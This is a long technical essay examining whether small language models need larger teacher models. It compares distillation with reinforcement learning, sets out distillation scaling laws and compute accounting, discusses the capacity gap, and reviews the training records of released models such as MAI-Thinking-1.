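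Mistral's small model got some indirect help from a larger one. The company began with 699,000 mathematics problems and kept the 501,000 whose answers a program could check. The larger model, Mistral Large 2, then attempted each problem 16 times, and Mistral removed the problems that the model never solved or solved too easily. Mistral trained a 24-billion-parameter model on the rest and used it to repeat the selection on the original set, which left 38,000 problems. The small model never saw Mistral Large 2's solutions, but the choice of problems strongly affects how often trial and error succeeds.

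For a developer who plans to use reinforcement learning anyway, the more useful comparison is between reinforcement learning alone and both methods together. Adding the teacher raised the score by about 4 points. Mistral's best small model had a larger teacher, but the model trained without one came close.

Other comparisons disagree, even for the same starting model. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-32B gained more from training on R1's solutions to just 920 past AIME problems than from reinforcement learning. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds reinforcement learning ahead for most base models, including Qwen2.5-32B, but its students saw only one teacher solution per question. The difficulty of the questions also matters. SimpleRL-Zoo is a project that applies reinforcement learning directly to base models of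 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Its largest model was comparatively weak, possibly because it was trained on the same questions as the 7-billion-parameter models, which were too easy for it.

### Reinforcement learning needs an occasional success

The usual explanation for a teacher's advantage is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model sometimes gets right. Suppose that a model solves a certain problem with probability p in each attempt. A group of K attempts then contains at least one success with probability

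1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If p is 0.1 per cent and the group has 16 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1.6 per cent, so the model usually learns nothing from the problem. p can easily be this small when solutions are long. In a simplified case, a model that gets each step of a ten-step solution right half the time will complete the solution about once in 1,024 attempts. If it got each step right nine times out of ten, it would succeed in 35 per cent of attempts. A teacher's solution shows the model all ten steps at once.

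*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) concludes from DeepSeek's results that small models are limited by exploration, not representation, meaning that they could hold the solution but would not find it, as with the narrow networks in the sparse parity puzzle. That cannot be true at every size. Boizard and colleagues had a 235-billion-parameter teacher answer the same questions with and without written reasoning, and trained students on each set of answers. With mathematical training questions, a 14-billion-parameter student scored 81.3 on open-ended mathematics after learning from answers with reasoning and 66.3 from answers without it. A 0.5-billion-parameter student scored 9.2 with the reasoning and 14.5 without it. At that size the student could not make use of the solutions it was given, so exploration was not the only obstacle.

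Researchers test the exploration account with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model makes n attempts at a problem and c of them are correct, Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation*, estimate it as

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. They then average over problems. For a problem with one correct attempt in 128, pass@1 is 0.8 per cent and pass@64 is 50 per cent. If training only makes a model produce its existing solutions more often, pass@1 should rise while pass@k at large k barely changes. If training adds solutions that the model would practically never have produced, pass@k should rise at large k as well.

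*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue et al., 2025) compared the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version trained by reinforcement learning and a version trained to imitate R1. The version that imitated R1 had a consistently and clearly higher pass@k than the base model. The paper describes reinforcement learning, by contrast, as bounded by what the base model can already do.

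Qwen's experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model suggests the same conclusion. Reinforcement learning left pass@64 unchanged at 90.0 on AIME 2024 and 83.3 on AIME 2025, although pass@1 rose by more than 12 points on both. On-policy distillation raised pass@64 to 93.3 and 86.7. But each exam has only 30 problems, so each increase amounts to one more problem, which is weak evidence that distillation extended the range of problems the student could solve.

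Pass@k is also an imperfect measure of reasoning. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would have about a 23 per cent chance of including the right one. A base model's score at large k may therefore include correct answers reached without sound reasoning, which would make the model look more capable than it is and hide some of what reinforcement learning had added.

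A low success rate at the start of training does not prove that a small model needs a teacher, because the rate can rise during training. In the ten-step example, a model could first practise on easier problems until it got each step right nine times out of ten. It would then succeed in about a third of its attempts at a problem it had almost never solved before, without a teacher. Mistral trained Magistral Medium in this way, adding harder problems as the model improved. Skills can also carry over between subjects. When Mistral trained a 24-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on mathematics alone, the model's score on LiveCodeBench rose from 22.7 to 38.3. Mistral did not report pass@k for that run, so the model may only have become more reliable on programs it could already write sometimes.

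Teachers have the same exploration problem. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *HEAL*, sampled 64 solutions to each AIME 2025 problem from Qwen3-32B, and for about 13 per cent of the problems none was correct. Developers usually keep only correct solutions, so the student gets no examples for the hardest problems. Zhang and colleagues instead give the teacher a hint based on the known answer, at the point in its reasoning where its uncertainty rises most sharply. The missing information then comes from whoever supplied the answer, so a larger model is not the only way to solve those problems.

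### Human solutions in place of a larger model

Mendes and colleagues tested whether people can supply the solutions that a small model fails to find. They collected 417 AIME problems from 1985 to 2023 that the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed to solve in 32 attempts. For each problem, they took a solution written by members of an online mathematics community.

Training a model to imitate such solutions directly makes it worse. Human experts write for other people, so they leave out steps that seem obvious and rarely include the false starts and corrections that help a model reason. Mendes and colleagues therefore gave the expert's solution to a frozen copy of the same small model and had it write out the reasoning in full. The student then learned from this expanded version, a form of self-distillation in which the teacher is no larger than the student.

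This created a new difficulty, because a model that knows where a solution is going may jump to the next result without deriving it. To discourage such jumps, the researchers used another copy that saw only the expert's intermediate results, and trained the student to differ from it. In the notation used earlier for distillation, with p for the student, q for the copy that sees the full solution and s for the copy that sees only the results, the loss at each token is

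KL(p ‖ q) − γ KL(p ‖ s)

where γ, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the second term. The student is pulled towards reasoning that depends on the full solution and away from reasoning that merely connects known results.

With this method, the student's pass@k rose on all the mathematics tests, and the advantage over the original model grew with k. Reinforcement learning on the same 417 problems lowered pass@k, as expected when a model almost never succeeds. Mendes and colleagues also trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on 669 olympiad proofs written by a coach of the American team. Ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards cannot use such problems because a program cannot check a proof by comparing final answers. Across the two sets of experiments, pass@128 improved by up to 31 per cent.

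This is good evidence that a larger teacher isn't needed when trial and error stops producing improvement. It also shows why developers still prefer one. Mendes and colleagues put the cost of an expert solution at upwards of $1,000. At that price, it would cost $800 million to buy 800,000 solutions, the number of examples R1 supplied for DeepSeek's small models. Their method reduces the number needed to fewer than a thousand, but the models they trained were already competent at mathematics, and so few solutions would not have taught them the subject from scratch.

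### Base models that had already learned from other models

The main weakness of all these experiments is that the copy "without a teacher" may have had one during pre-training. DeepSeek trained V3-Base, the base model behind R1, on web pages and e-books and added no synthetic data. But *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that some of those pages contained many answers by OpenAI's models, so V3-Base may have learned from them indirectly. DeepSeek also thinks that the large amount of mathematics and code in this text gave the model many examples of reasoning, so it could already produce plausible solutions and reinforcement learning could pick out the good ones.

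The Qwen team deliberately had its previous generation of models, including specialised ones for mathematics and programming, write trillions of tokens of textbooks, questions with answers, and code to pre-train Qwen3. A developer can choose not to distil, and Microsoft AI (2026) reports that it did not distil from other companies' models for MAI-Thinking-1, but keeping model-written text out of data from the open web is harder.

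If the small model saw larger models' solutions during pre-training, this affects the level that the copy without a teacher reaches, and its success is weaker evidence of what a small model could discover alone. It does not explain the gaps in the tables, because both copies in each experiment start from the same model. DeepSeek chose Qwen2-Math-7B for one of its experiments to reduce this problem. Qwen released that model in August 2024, a month before OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, so it could not have learned from o1's reasoning. It could still have learned from the ordinary answers of earlier large models.

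An earlier teacher is easy to overlook when a small model appears to improve on its own. In *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (September 2026), Qwen3-8B improves from 19.5 to about 65 per cent within 50 training steps without a larger model, while a run of ordinary reinforcement learning stays near 20 per cent. But the Qwen team had made Qwen3-8B by distillation, and had trained it to answer either directly or after long reasoning. In the team's own tests, it scored 20.9 on AIME 2025 with reasoning switched off and 67.3 with it on. In the self-improvement experiment, its average answer grew from about 3,900 tokens to about 19,000. The two sets of scores may come from different problems, but they suggest that the method largely brought back reasoning the model had learned from its teachers.

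### What a clean test would look like

A clean test would have to start with pre-training. Researchers could train a small base model only on text written before chatbot answers began to fill the web in late 2022, or on later text that they could trace to human authors. If this left too little text, the model could generate more. *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026) describes a method in which a model uses a fixed amount of human text to generate more pre-training data for itself, without distillation from an existing instruction-tuned model. Yang compares the result with ordinary pre-training at equal compute, which separates the benefit of the new text from the benefit of training for longer.

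From this base model, the researchers would train four copies on the same problems. One would use reinforcement learning alone, and another would learn from a much larger model trained on the same clean text. A third could learn from human solutions by the method of Mendes and colleagues. The fourth would learn from a teacher of its own size that had already had a great deal of reinforcement learning. *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (2026) includes such a pair, in which a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model learns from another copy of itself that has trained on about 57,000 difficult mathematics problems. The model that supplies the training signal can even be smaller than the student. *Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tests set-ups that use the difference between a 1.7-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning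 to train an 8-billion-parameter model. Both studies separate the size of the teacher from its training, but because they use Qwen3 models, they do not remove the problem of model-written text in pre-training.

A fair comparison would give the copy without a teacher a well-tuned recipe and problems that grow harder as it improves, with no larger model selecting the problems or grading the answers. It would also test several compute budgets, up to at least the combined compute of the large teacher and its student. The final test should be new and have far more than 30 problems. With only 30, the random choice of problems can alone produce a standard error of up to 9 percentage points, which is larger than most of the differences Mistral found.

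If the copy without a teacher caught up with more training, that would refute the strong version of the claim for those problems and show how much extra training a teacher saves. If a teacher of the student's own size helped as much as the large one, the benefit would have come from the teacher's better training, and its number of parameters would not have mattered. The strong version would gain real support only if the copy without a teacher levelled off well below the others, however long it trained.

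## Compute accounting: what a distilled model costs when its teacher is counted

DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral each compared small models with and without a teacher at only one or two budgets, and none of them counted the compute used to train the teacher. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), from a group based mostly at Apple, covers a range of budgets and counts the teacher's training compute, for ordinary text prediction. The researchers trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. The students learned only from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, on text that the teacher had not seen. In some runs the researchers kept the teachers fixed and varied the students' size and data. In others they kept the students fixed and varied how a teacher's training compute was split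 between parameters and tokens. They fitted a formula to 697 distillation runs.

The formula gives the student's loss on new text, which is the average of −log(probability of the actual next token). A loss of 2.3 means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 10 per cent. For ordinary training, with N parameters and D tokens, the loss is

L(N, D) = E + (A / N^α + B / D^β)^γ

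E, which they estimate at 1.22, is the part that no model can remove because text is partly unpredictable. The rest shrinks as the model or its data grows. For a distilled student the formula is

L_S = L_T + g × L_T^(−c₀) × (A′ / N_S^α′ + B′ / D_S^β′)^γ′

g = [1 + (L_T / (d₁ × L̃))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁)

L_T is the teacher's loss, N_S is the student's number of parameters, and D_S is the number of tokens it learns from. L̃ is the loss the same student would reach by ordinary training on D_S tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants. A student with unlimited size and data would match the teacher's loss, so everything after L_T measures how far a real student falls short of copying its teacher. The factor g is close to 0 for a weak teacher, which the student can copy almost perfectly, and close to 1 for a teacher far better than the student could become alone.

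The formula omits the teacher's parameter count and number of training tokens. Teachers of different sizes with the same loss produced students with about the same loss, so a smaller teacher trained for longer could replace a larger one trained for less time. In these experiments, a student needed a teacher that predicted text well, and having many parameters was only one way for a teacher to achieve that.

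### When a teacher saves compute

By the rules of thumb given earlier, distillation has three costs:

total compute ≈ 6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T

These are training the student, running the teacher (with N_T parameters) on the student's text, and training the teacher on its own D_T tokens. Busbridge and colleagues used a more exact count, since the rules are inaccurate for small models that read long texts. They then compared the best distilled student with the best ordinarily trained student of the same size, at equal total compute:

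| Costs counted besides the student's training | Situation | Better method |
|---|---|---|
| None | The teacher exists and its outputs are stored, or many students share the cost | Distillation, up to a certain budget |
| Running the teacher | The teacher exists for another purpose | Distillation, up to a certain budget |
| Training the teacher | New teacher, stored outputs | Ordinary training |
| Both | New teacher for a single student | Ordinary training |

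Distillation outperforms ordinary training up to a compute budget that grows with the student's size. But when the compute used to train the teacher is counted in full, ordinary training does better at every budget except the very largest, where the two methods perform equally well. Busbridge and colleagues argue that this was to be expected, since otherwise training the student through a second model would work better than training it directly on what it is supposed to predict. Their argument is plausible but not a proof, because gradient training can miss solutions that a network could represent, as it does with sparse parity, and a teacher can then help.

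If a developer's compute budget has to cover training and running the teacher as well as training the student, the best teacher is only slightly larger than the student. Running a much larger teacher on every token takes too much compute, and the developer does better to train a moderately sized teacher on more text. The very large teachers that companies use in practice make sense mainly because the companies already have them.

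Storing a teacher's full set of output probabilities for reuse takes 129 kilobytes per token with a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, or roughly 260 petabytes for 2 trillion tokens. Keeping only the 128 most likely tokens at each position raised the student's loss by 0.11, but giving ordinary training a 30 per cent weight in the loss function brought the student's loss back to within 0.01 of its value with the full set.

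### One student, with its teacher's bill

Suppose a company trains a teacher with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The teacher then writes 1 trillion tokens, and a student with 8 billion parameters trains on them once.

- Training the teacher: 6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP
- Writing the text: 2 × 400 billion × 1 trillion = 8 × 10²³ FLOP
- Training the student: 6 × 8 billion × 1 trillion = 4.8 × 10²² FLOP

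| Costs included | Total FLOP | Multiple of the student's training |
|---|---|---|
| Student's training only | 4.8 × 10²² | 1 |
| Student's training and writing | 8.5 × 10²³ | 18 |
| Student's and teacher's training | 3.60 × 10²⁵ | 751 |
| All three | 3.68 × 10²⁵ | 768 |

A student model's compute total can be small or extremely large depending on what is counted, so it matters whether a legal compute threshold includes the teacher. Even leaving out the teacher's training, a teacher about 50 times the student's size uses about 17 times as much compute to write the text as the student uses to learn from it. For a single pass over text of any length, this ratio is N_T / (3 × N_S), where N_T and N_S are the numbers of parameters the teacher and student use per token. The ratio can be much lower when the teacher uses few of its parameters at a time. For DeepSeek's R1, with 37 billion active parameters,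 and its 32-billion-parameter student, it is about 0.4, not counting solutions that DeepSeek discarded. For a model like Microsoft's phi-4, the compute used to write the text is in addition to the training compute.

The teacher's cost per student falls as more students share it, but by how much depends on whether they also share the text:

| Number of students | FLOP per student, shared text | Teacher's share of that | FLOP per student, new text for each |
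|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.68 × 10²⁵ | 99.9% | 3.68 × 10²⁵ |
| 10 | 3.73 × 10²⁴ | 98.7% | 4.45 × 10²⁴ |
| 100 | 4.16 × 10²³ | 88.5% | 1.21 × 10²⁴ |
| 1,000 | 8.48 × 10²² | 43.4% | 8.84 × 10²³ |

If all the students train on the same text from the teacher, the teacher's share of the total compute drops below half at about 770 students. If the teacher writes new text for each student, its share never falls below 94 per cent. If the teacher also serves paying customers, the compute used to train it need not all be counted toward the students, because the developer would have trained it anyway.

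Running the student takes 1.6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token, one fiftieth of the teacher's 8 × 10¹¹. A company that already has the teacher therefore saves as much compute as it used to write the text and train the student once the student has processed about 1.1 trillion tokens in the teacher's place.

The company could instead skip the teacher and use the 8.5 × 10²³ FLOP for ordinary training, which is enough to train the student on 17.7 trillion tokens of existing text. If we extend the fitted formulas to these sizes and treat the teacher's text as equivalent to its probabilities, the ordinary student has a lower loss than the distilled one, roughly 1.84 against 1.90. This is a long extrapolation, since the teacher here is over 30 times the size of any that Busbridge and colleagues trained. The comparison also concerns predicting general text, whereas companies often distil to teach something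 narrower, such as solving mathematics problems at length.

### What the strong version of the claim has to survive

Busbridge and colleagues find that, given enough data, ordinary training always reaches the same loss as distillation from the best possible teacher, and a lower loss than distillation from any other teacher. Their explanation is that a teacher changes how training finds the student's parameters but not what those parameters can represent. When they let the data grow without limit in the formulas for the two methods, the lowest achievable losses agreed for models from 100 million to 100 billion parameters.

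For text prediction, these results are evidence against the strong version of the claim. They are compatible with the weak version, but only when the student's training budget is not too large and the teacher already exists or has other uses.

But loss on web text is an incomplete measure of capability. Most of the models scored close to chance on tests of school mathematics and broad knowledge, so the experiments provide almost no evidence about reasoning. Developers may also not have enough data. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) describes them as running short of fresh text and having to use more compute to repeat, paraphrase or distill what they have. For a large enough student, the text could run out before ordinary training catches up. The shortage of data would then make a teacher necessary in practice, although a 400-billion-parameter model would not be the only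 possible remedy.

### Better teachers that produce worse students

A better teacher sometimes produces a worse student, an effect researchers call the capacity gap. With the fitted constants, the formula gives a loss of 2.79 for a student with 198 million parameters trained in the ordinary way on 4 billion tokens. Teachers with losses of 2.4, 2.2 and 2.0 lower the student's loss to 2.64, 2.58 and 2.54. A teacher at 1.8 brings no further gain, and one at 1.6 raises the student's loss to 2.61. Beyond some point, the gap between the student's loss and the teacher's grows faster than the teacher's loss falls. A teacher at 1.8 would have to be better than a 12.6-billion-parameter model trained on 512 billion tokens, so the results for the strongest teachers are extrapolations, but Busbridge and colleagues also saw such reversals in their runs.

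In a simplified mathematical model from the Apple paper, teacher and student each combine a number of basic functions, under a limit on the total weight they can give them. Once the teacher has more functions than the student, it puts part of its weight on functions the student lacks. That leaves less weight for the functions they share, so the student copies a weakened version of those. In an experiment with small networks, giving a teacher of fixed size more training data also eventually harmed the student. The effect on the student therefore depends on how much more the teacher has learned, and the teacher's size matters only because it affects this. The best teacher also depends on how long the student trains, as Song and Zheng point out in their summary of the Apple results.

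The effect also appears in training for mathematics. In *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested all 25 teacher-student pairs of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They first trained the teachers by reinforcement learning on school and competition mathematics. The smallest student peaked at 40.8 per cent on new problems with a 3-billion-parameter teacher, but at only 39.0 per cent with a 7-billion-parameter teacher and 37.7 per cent with a 14-billion-parameter one. Larger students gained from larger teachers. The 7-billion-parameter student's peak rose from 72.7 per cent with the smallest teacher to 81.9 per cent with the largest, although across all pairs most of the gain came from teachers up to about the student's own size.

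For the strong version, the most informative comparison is with students that had no larger teacher. At all five sizes, learning from a teacher of the same size came within half a percentage point of applying reinforcement learning to the student directly. Every student also outperformed any teacher smaller than itself. So on these fairly easy problems, the scarce input was reinforcement learning, which a developer could do on a small model. The earlier caution about model-written text in Qwen's pre-training applies here too.

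Bao and colleagues estimate that of two teachers with the same score, the smaller one teaches better, whereas the Apple group's *Distillation Scaling Laws* finds that size makes no difference once the loss is equal. Bao and colleagues have only slim evidence for their estimate, because size and score rose together almost perfectly among their main teachers, and only eight additional runs allowed them to separate the two. Both findings could hold, since Bao and colleagues measured the accuracy of students that wrote their own solutions, not the loss on existing text.

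The capacity gap should worry developers less often than earlier studies suggested, according to Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*. Those studies kept only the problems that both the weak and the strong teacher solved, which discarded the strong teacher's additional solutions. They also compared students only with one another. When Kajitsuka and colleagues included the students' scores from before distillation, they found that most students had become worse at mathematics, whichever teacher they had.

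The researchers then chose 15 puzzle-like tasks on which students had more to learn, and kept every correct solution. With teachers of 14 and 72 billion parameters, signs of a capacity gap appeared on eight of the 11 tasks where distillation worked. With a teacher that reasoned briefly and one that reasoned at length, these signs appeared on only two of 10. Where one teacher was much more accurate than the other, its students were as good or better. A further test suggested that strong teachers helped mainly by supplying more correct examples, and less by reasoning better in each one. These results are mostly from single runs on small tests, but they fit the rule that a much more accurate teacher is usually worth having, while a slightly better one may not be.

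One proposed remedy is to start with an easier teacher and switch to a stronger one as the student improves, much like using a teacher's half-trained checkpoints in the parity puzzle. *Curriculum Learning-Guided Progressive Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) extends this approach by also considering how difficult each example is.

### Satellite images: a student that did need its teacher

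The strongest evidence for large teachers comes from outside language modelling. TESSERA v2 is a model that condenses a year of satellite observations of each ten-metre square of land into 128 numbers, which other programs use to map crops, forests or cities. In *TESSERA v2*, Ball, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained teachers with 0.5, 1 and 2 billion parameters and distilled each into a student with 44 million. The students' average scores on 15 tasks rose with the size of the teacher, from 0.563 to 0.584 to 0.593, with no sign of a capacity gap, in which a student learns less well from a teacher that is much larger than it is.

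The researchers also trained the same 44-million-parameter network without a teacher, on as much data as the largest teacher had received and until it stopped improving. It scored 0.527, while a 1-million-parameter student distilled from the 2-billion-parameter teacher scored 0.560. They conclude that 44 million parameters are enough to "host" what the teacher learned but not to "discover" it. This is almost the same wording as the claim that large models are needed to discover capabilities but not to run them.

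The experiment does not settle whether a small network needs a large teacher, because the two small networks were trained towards different goals. The one without a teacher had to produce matching descriptions from different samples of the same year's observations. In 395 training runs, Ball and colleagues found that success at this goal barely predicted success on the mapping tasks (a correlation of −0.18). The distilled network had to reproduce the output of a teacher that was already good at those tasks. A better goal might have helped the small network to learn on its own, and the researchers did not try a teacher of its own size. The network without a teacher also received as much data as the large teacher but only a small fraction of its compute. The researchers do establish that this recipe needed the large teacher and that the teacher was worth the compute it required. One pass over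 the world's land takes the teacher about 100 years on a single H100 chip and the 44-million-parameter student about two, and four students of different sizes were distilled from the same teacher.

### Many weak examples or fewer strong ones

When a teacher writes text, a developer can also choose between a few examples from a large model and many from a small one. *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better* (Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) compared the two options at equal compute, using Google's Gemma 2 models. The 9-billion-parameter model can write three solutions with the compute the 27-billion-parameter model needs for one. The smaller model's solutions covered more problems and were more varied, though more of them reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. Models trained on them generally did better than models trained on the larger model's solutions, even when the student was the 27-billion-parameter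 model itself.

Later work found a similar pattern for synthetic data in pre-training, where a model rewrites web pages as exercises, tables or questions and answers. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports that text from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters was better training data than text from one with 3 billion, but text from one with 70 billion was no better than the 8-billion model's and sometimes worse. In *BeyondWeb* (2025), training on text from a 3-billion-parameter rewriter improved the model by 3.3 percentage points over training on ordinary web text, and using an 8-billion-parameter rewriter improved it by 3.7.

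*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) puts the threshold lower still, at about 1 billion parameters. The researchers used Gemma 3 models of five sizes to rewrite web pages as mathematics problems, then trained student models on a mixture of these problems and the original text. A student with 6.2 billion parameters scored 14.4 on average with a 0.27-billion-parameter rewriter, 16.9 with a 1-billion one, and 16.7, 17.1 and 16.7 with rewriters of 4, 12 and 27 billion. Only a more complicated set of instructions needed a 4-billion-parameter rewriter.

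This weakens half of Karpathy's argument, the claim that a large model has to do the rewriting. The rewriter does not need to know the facts, because they are already in the text it rewrites. In several of these experiments it was smaller than the model that learned from its text. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) also reports gains where the rewriter and the student were the same size, at 3 or 8 billion parameters. But the small rewriters depended indirectly on a larger teacher, because Google had trained the Gemma 3 models by distillation. The results also come from short training runs on general text, and a model with 1 billion parameters could not have written the olympiad proofs that small models learned from in 2026.

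### Shrinking the large model itself

The advice to train a large model to get a small one is older than Karpathy's post. *Train Large, Then Compress* (Li, Wallace and colleagues, 2020) found that large text models reached a given accuracy with less training compute than small ones, if training stopped early. The large models also lost less accuracy when the researchers removed parameters or stored them less precisely. A heavily compressed large model was therefore more accurate than a lightly compressed small one of the same size in memory.

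In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that developers had been training models that were too large on too little text, and recommended about 20 tokens per parameter. Developers of small models then used far more tokens per parameter than that. Distillation has since become common too, and *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) notes its growing use in pre-training the best small language models.

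Compression also affects some abilities more than others. In *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression* (2026), distillation improved compressed models' question answering under both training recipes tested, while their losses on mathematics and code changed by hundredths to tenths of a nat (the unit of loss used above). Repeating the same examples too often reversed the gain in question answering. An estimate of what distillation saves for one skill can therefore be wrong for another.

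## Training records: released models made with and without a larger teacher

Developers' reports on released models show which ones were trained on the output of other models. A capable small model trained without a larger teacher would be a counterexample to the claim that large models are needed to discover capabilities. Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 is the best-documented model trained without an outside teacher, but it is large, and the small model Microsoft released alongside it started from a version of it.

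### Models with a larger teacher

DistilBERT is an early example of a released model that learned from a larger one, the text model BERT. According to an article by Epoch AI and contributors from Google DeepMind, DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of BERT's capabilities with 40 per cent fewer parameters, and its training took 3 per cent as much compute as BERT's. It took this little compute only because BERT already existed, and a developer starting from nothing would have needed 103 per cent of BERT's compute to train both models.

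Microsoft's phi models, which began with phi-1 in 2023, were trained largely on text generated by stronger models. Epoch AI estimates that generating this text for phi-4 with OpenAI's GPT-4o took about a quarter as much compute as phi-4's pre-training, and calls phi-4 a relatively extreme case. That is still far below the factor of 17 in the worked example above, where the student trained on each synthetic token once and on nothing else. Training on the same synthetic text several times can lower the ratio, as can mixing in human text, which takes no compute to generate. The estimate excludes the training of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had built for its own customers.

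Meta distilled its small and medium-sized Llama 4 models from a larger one, Behemoth. Epoch AI describes the medium-sized model, Maverick, more precisely as "codistilled", meaning that it learned from Behemoth while Behemoth was still training. A very large model can therefore be a useful teacher before it is finished, and even if its developer never releases it. Learning from an unfinished teacher might also help the student. In the parity puzzle, a half-trained teacher was more useful than a finished one, but most language tasks already reward partial progress, so the advantage may not carry over to them.

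The records of phi-4 and Llama 4 do not show how good these models would have been if Microsoft and Meta had spent the compute on ordinary training.

### A large model without an outside teacher

Microsoft AI's technical report *MAI-Thinking-1* describes a reasoning model the company released in June 2026. The model has about 1 trillion parameters and uses 35 billion of them on each token. Microsoft AI pre-trained it on 30 trillion tokens, more than half of them code. Mid-training used another 3.55 trillion tokens from the same sources, with a larger share of science and mathematics and longer passages. The company added no text written by language models at either stage.

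The usual rule gives an estimate of the compute:

6 × 34.7 billion active parameters × 33.55 trillion tokens ≈ 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This covers pre-training and mid-training but leaves out reinforcement learning, which may add a lot. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an earlier large model that learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, used about a fifth as much compute for that step as its base model used for pre-training. The same proportion would bring MAI-Thinking-1's total to about 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The true figure could be higher, because Microsoft AI ran three separate courses of reinforcement learning, and its largest reinforcement learning job used 4,864 chips, compared with 8,192 for most of pre-training.

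R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 10 to 71 per cent in 8,000 training steps, but its base model's training data included web pages containing answers by OpenAI's models. Microsoft AI repeated the experiment with a model trained on text from which it had tried to remove such answers. Before reinforcement learning, the model had not trained on reasoning traces, the long working-out that reasoning models write before they answer. At first, Microsoft AI gave the model a short instruction to think before answering.

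Microsoft AI used two checks to select training problems. The model first made 16 attempts at a problem, and the problem passed only if between one and 12 of them succeeded. The model then made 128 attempts, and Microsoft AI kept the problem only if between 13 and 102 of those were correct. A problem that the model could solve once in a hundred attempts would pass the first check about 15 per cent of the time but almost never pass the second. The model therefore learned only from problems that it already solved at least one time in ten.

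MAI-Thinking-1 still reached 97 per cent on AIME 2025, because as it improved it could solve problems that had been too hard for it before. This required a very large stock of problems at every level of difficulty. Microsoft AI collected more than 5 million in mathematics and science, plus 160,000 from programming contests. It also raised the limit on the length of the model's answers during training, from 8,000 tokens to 128,000. A small model might be able to improve in the same way, but it would have to solve enough of the easiest problems to get started, and MAI-Thinking-1 could do that because it had a very capable base model.

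The model did learn from people, a stronger source of another kind. Many of the mathematics and science problems came with answers from textbooks, academic documents, forums and competitions. For software engineering, Microsoft AI started with 102 million pull requests, which are changes that programmers propose to a shared project. It kept 265,617 for which it could rebuild the project and confirm that certain tests failed before the change and passed after it. During reinforcement learning, the model was told whether its own attempt passed but was not shown the programmer's solution. However, its pre-training data had included a great many human solutions.

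Microsoft AI avoided having another company's model write the solutions, but it did use other language models to prepare the material. They extracted questions from documents, rewrote some so that a program could check the answers, and rated their difficulty by trying to solve them. They also invented more than 150 simulated workplaces, with 130,000 tasks, in which the model could practise using software tools. Two models from Alibaba's Qwen family helped choose the pre-training text, one by detecting near-duplicates and the other by grading web pages about code. These two could only keep or discard text, much as Mistral Large 2 chose problems for Mistral's small model.

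The table compares the result with the scores other developers reported for their own models. SWE-Bench tests whether a model can fix problems in real software projects, and Terminal-Bench tests whether it can carry out tasks by typing commands.

| Test | MAI-Thinking-1 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Kimi K2.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 97.0 | 93.1 | – | 95.6 |
| AIME 2026 | 94.5 | – | 96.4 | – |
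| GPQA Diamond | 84.2 | 82.4 | 90.5 | 89.9 |
| LiveCodeBench, version 6 | 87.7 | 83.3 | 89.6 | – |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 73.5 | 73.1 | 80.2 | 79.6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 52.8 | – | 58.6 | – |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 46.0 | 46.4 | 66.7 | 59.1 |

MAI-Thinking-1 scores about the same as DeepSeek V3.2, which has a similar number of active parameters. It scores lower than Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on every test they share. That gap can't be attributed to the lack of an outside teacher, because the companies differ in many other ways. For example, Microsoft AI points out that it had not trained the model on tasks like those in Terminal-Bench. The scores do show that a developer can reach this level without training on reasoning from another company's model.

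Leaving out synthetic data did not visibly harm the base model either. It predicted held-out code, science, mathematics and question-and-answer text better than the base models of DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2, and only the larger DeepSeek V4 Pro did better. Microsoft AI chose these tests, and a model trained on human text may have an advantage in predicting other human text.

Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026) argues that capabilities should be "learned, not inherited", because a model that imitates a teacher remains tied to the teacher's design and adapts poorly to new situations. It does not compare the model with a version that had an outside teacher. Mistral's best small model had imitated a teacher before its reinforcement learning, which counts against the argument at least for small models.

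### Teachers that are older but no larger

Microsoft AI used distillation with its own models as the teachers. It calls one of its methods self-distillation, but this method doesn't use the expert solutions that gave the teacher its advantage in Mendes and colleagues' version. During reinforcement learning, Microsoft AI saved the model's successful solutions. It then trained a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning to imitate those solutions, and continued reinforcement learning from there. About a million solutions were enough for the copy to match its teacher.

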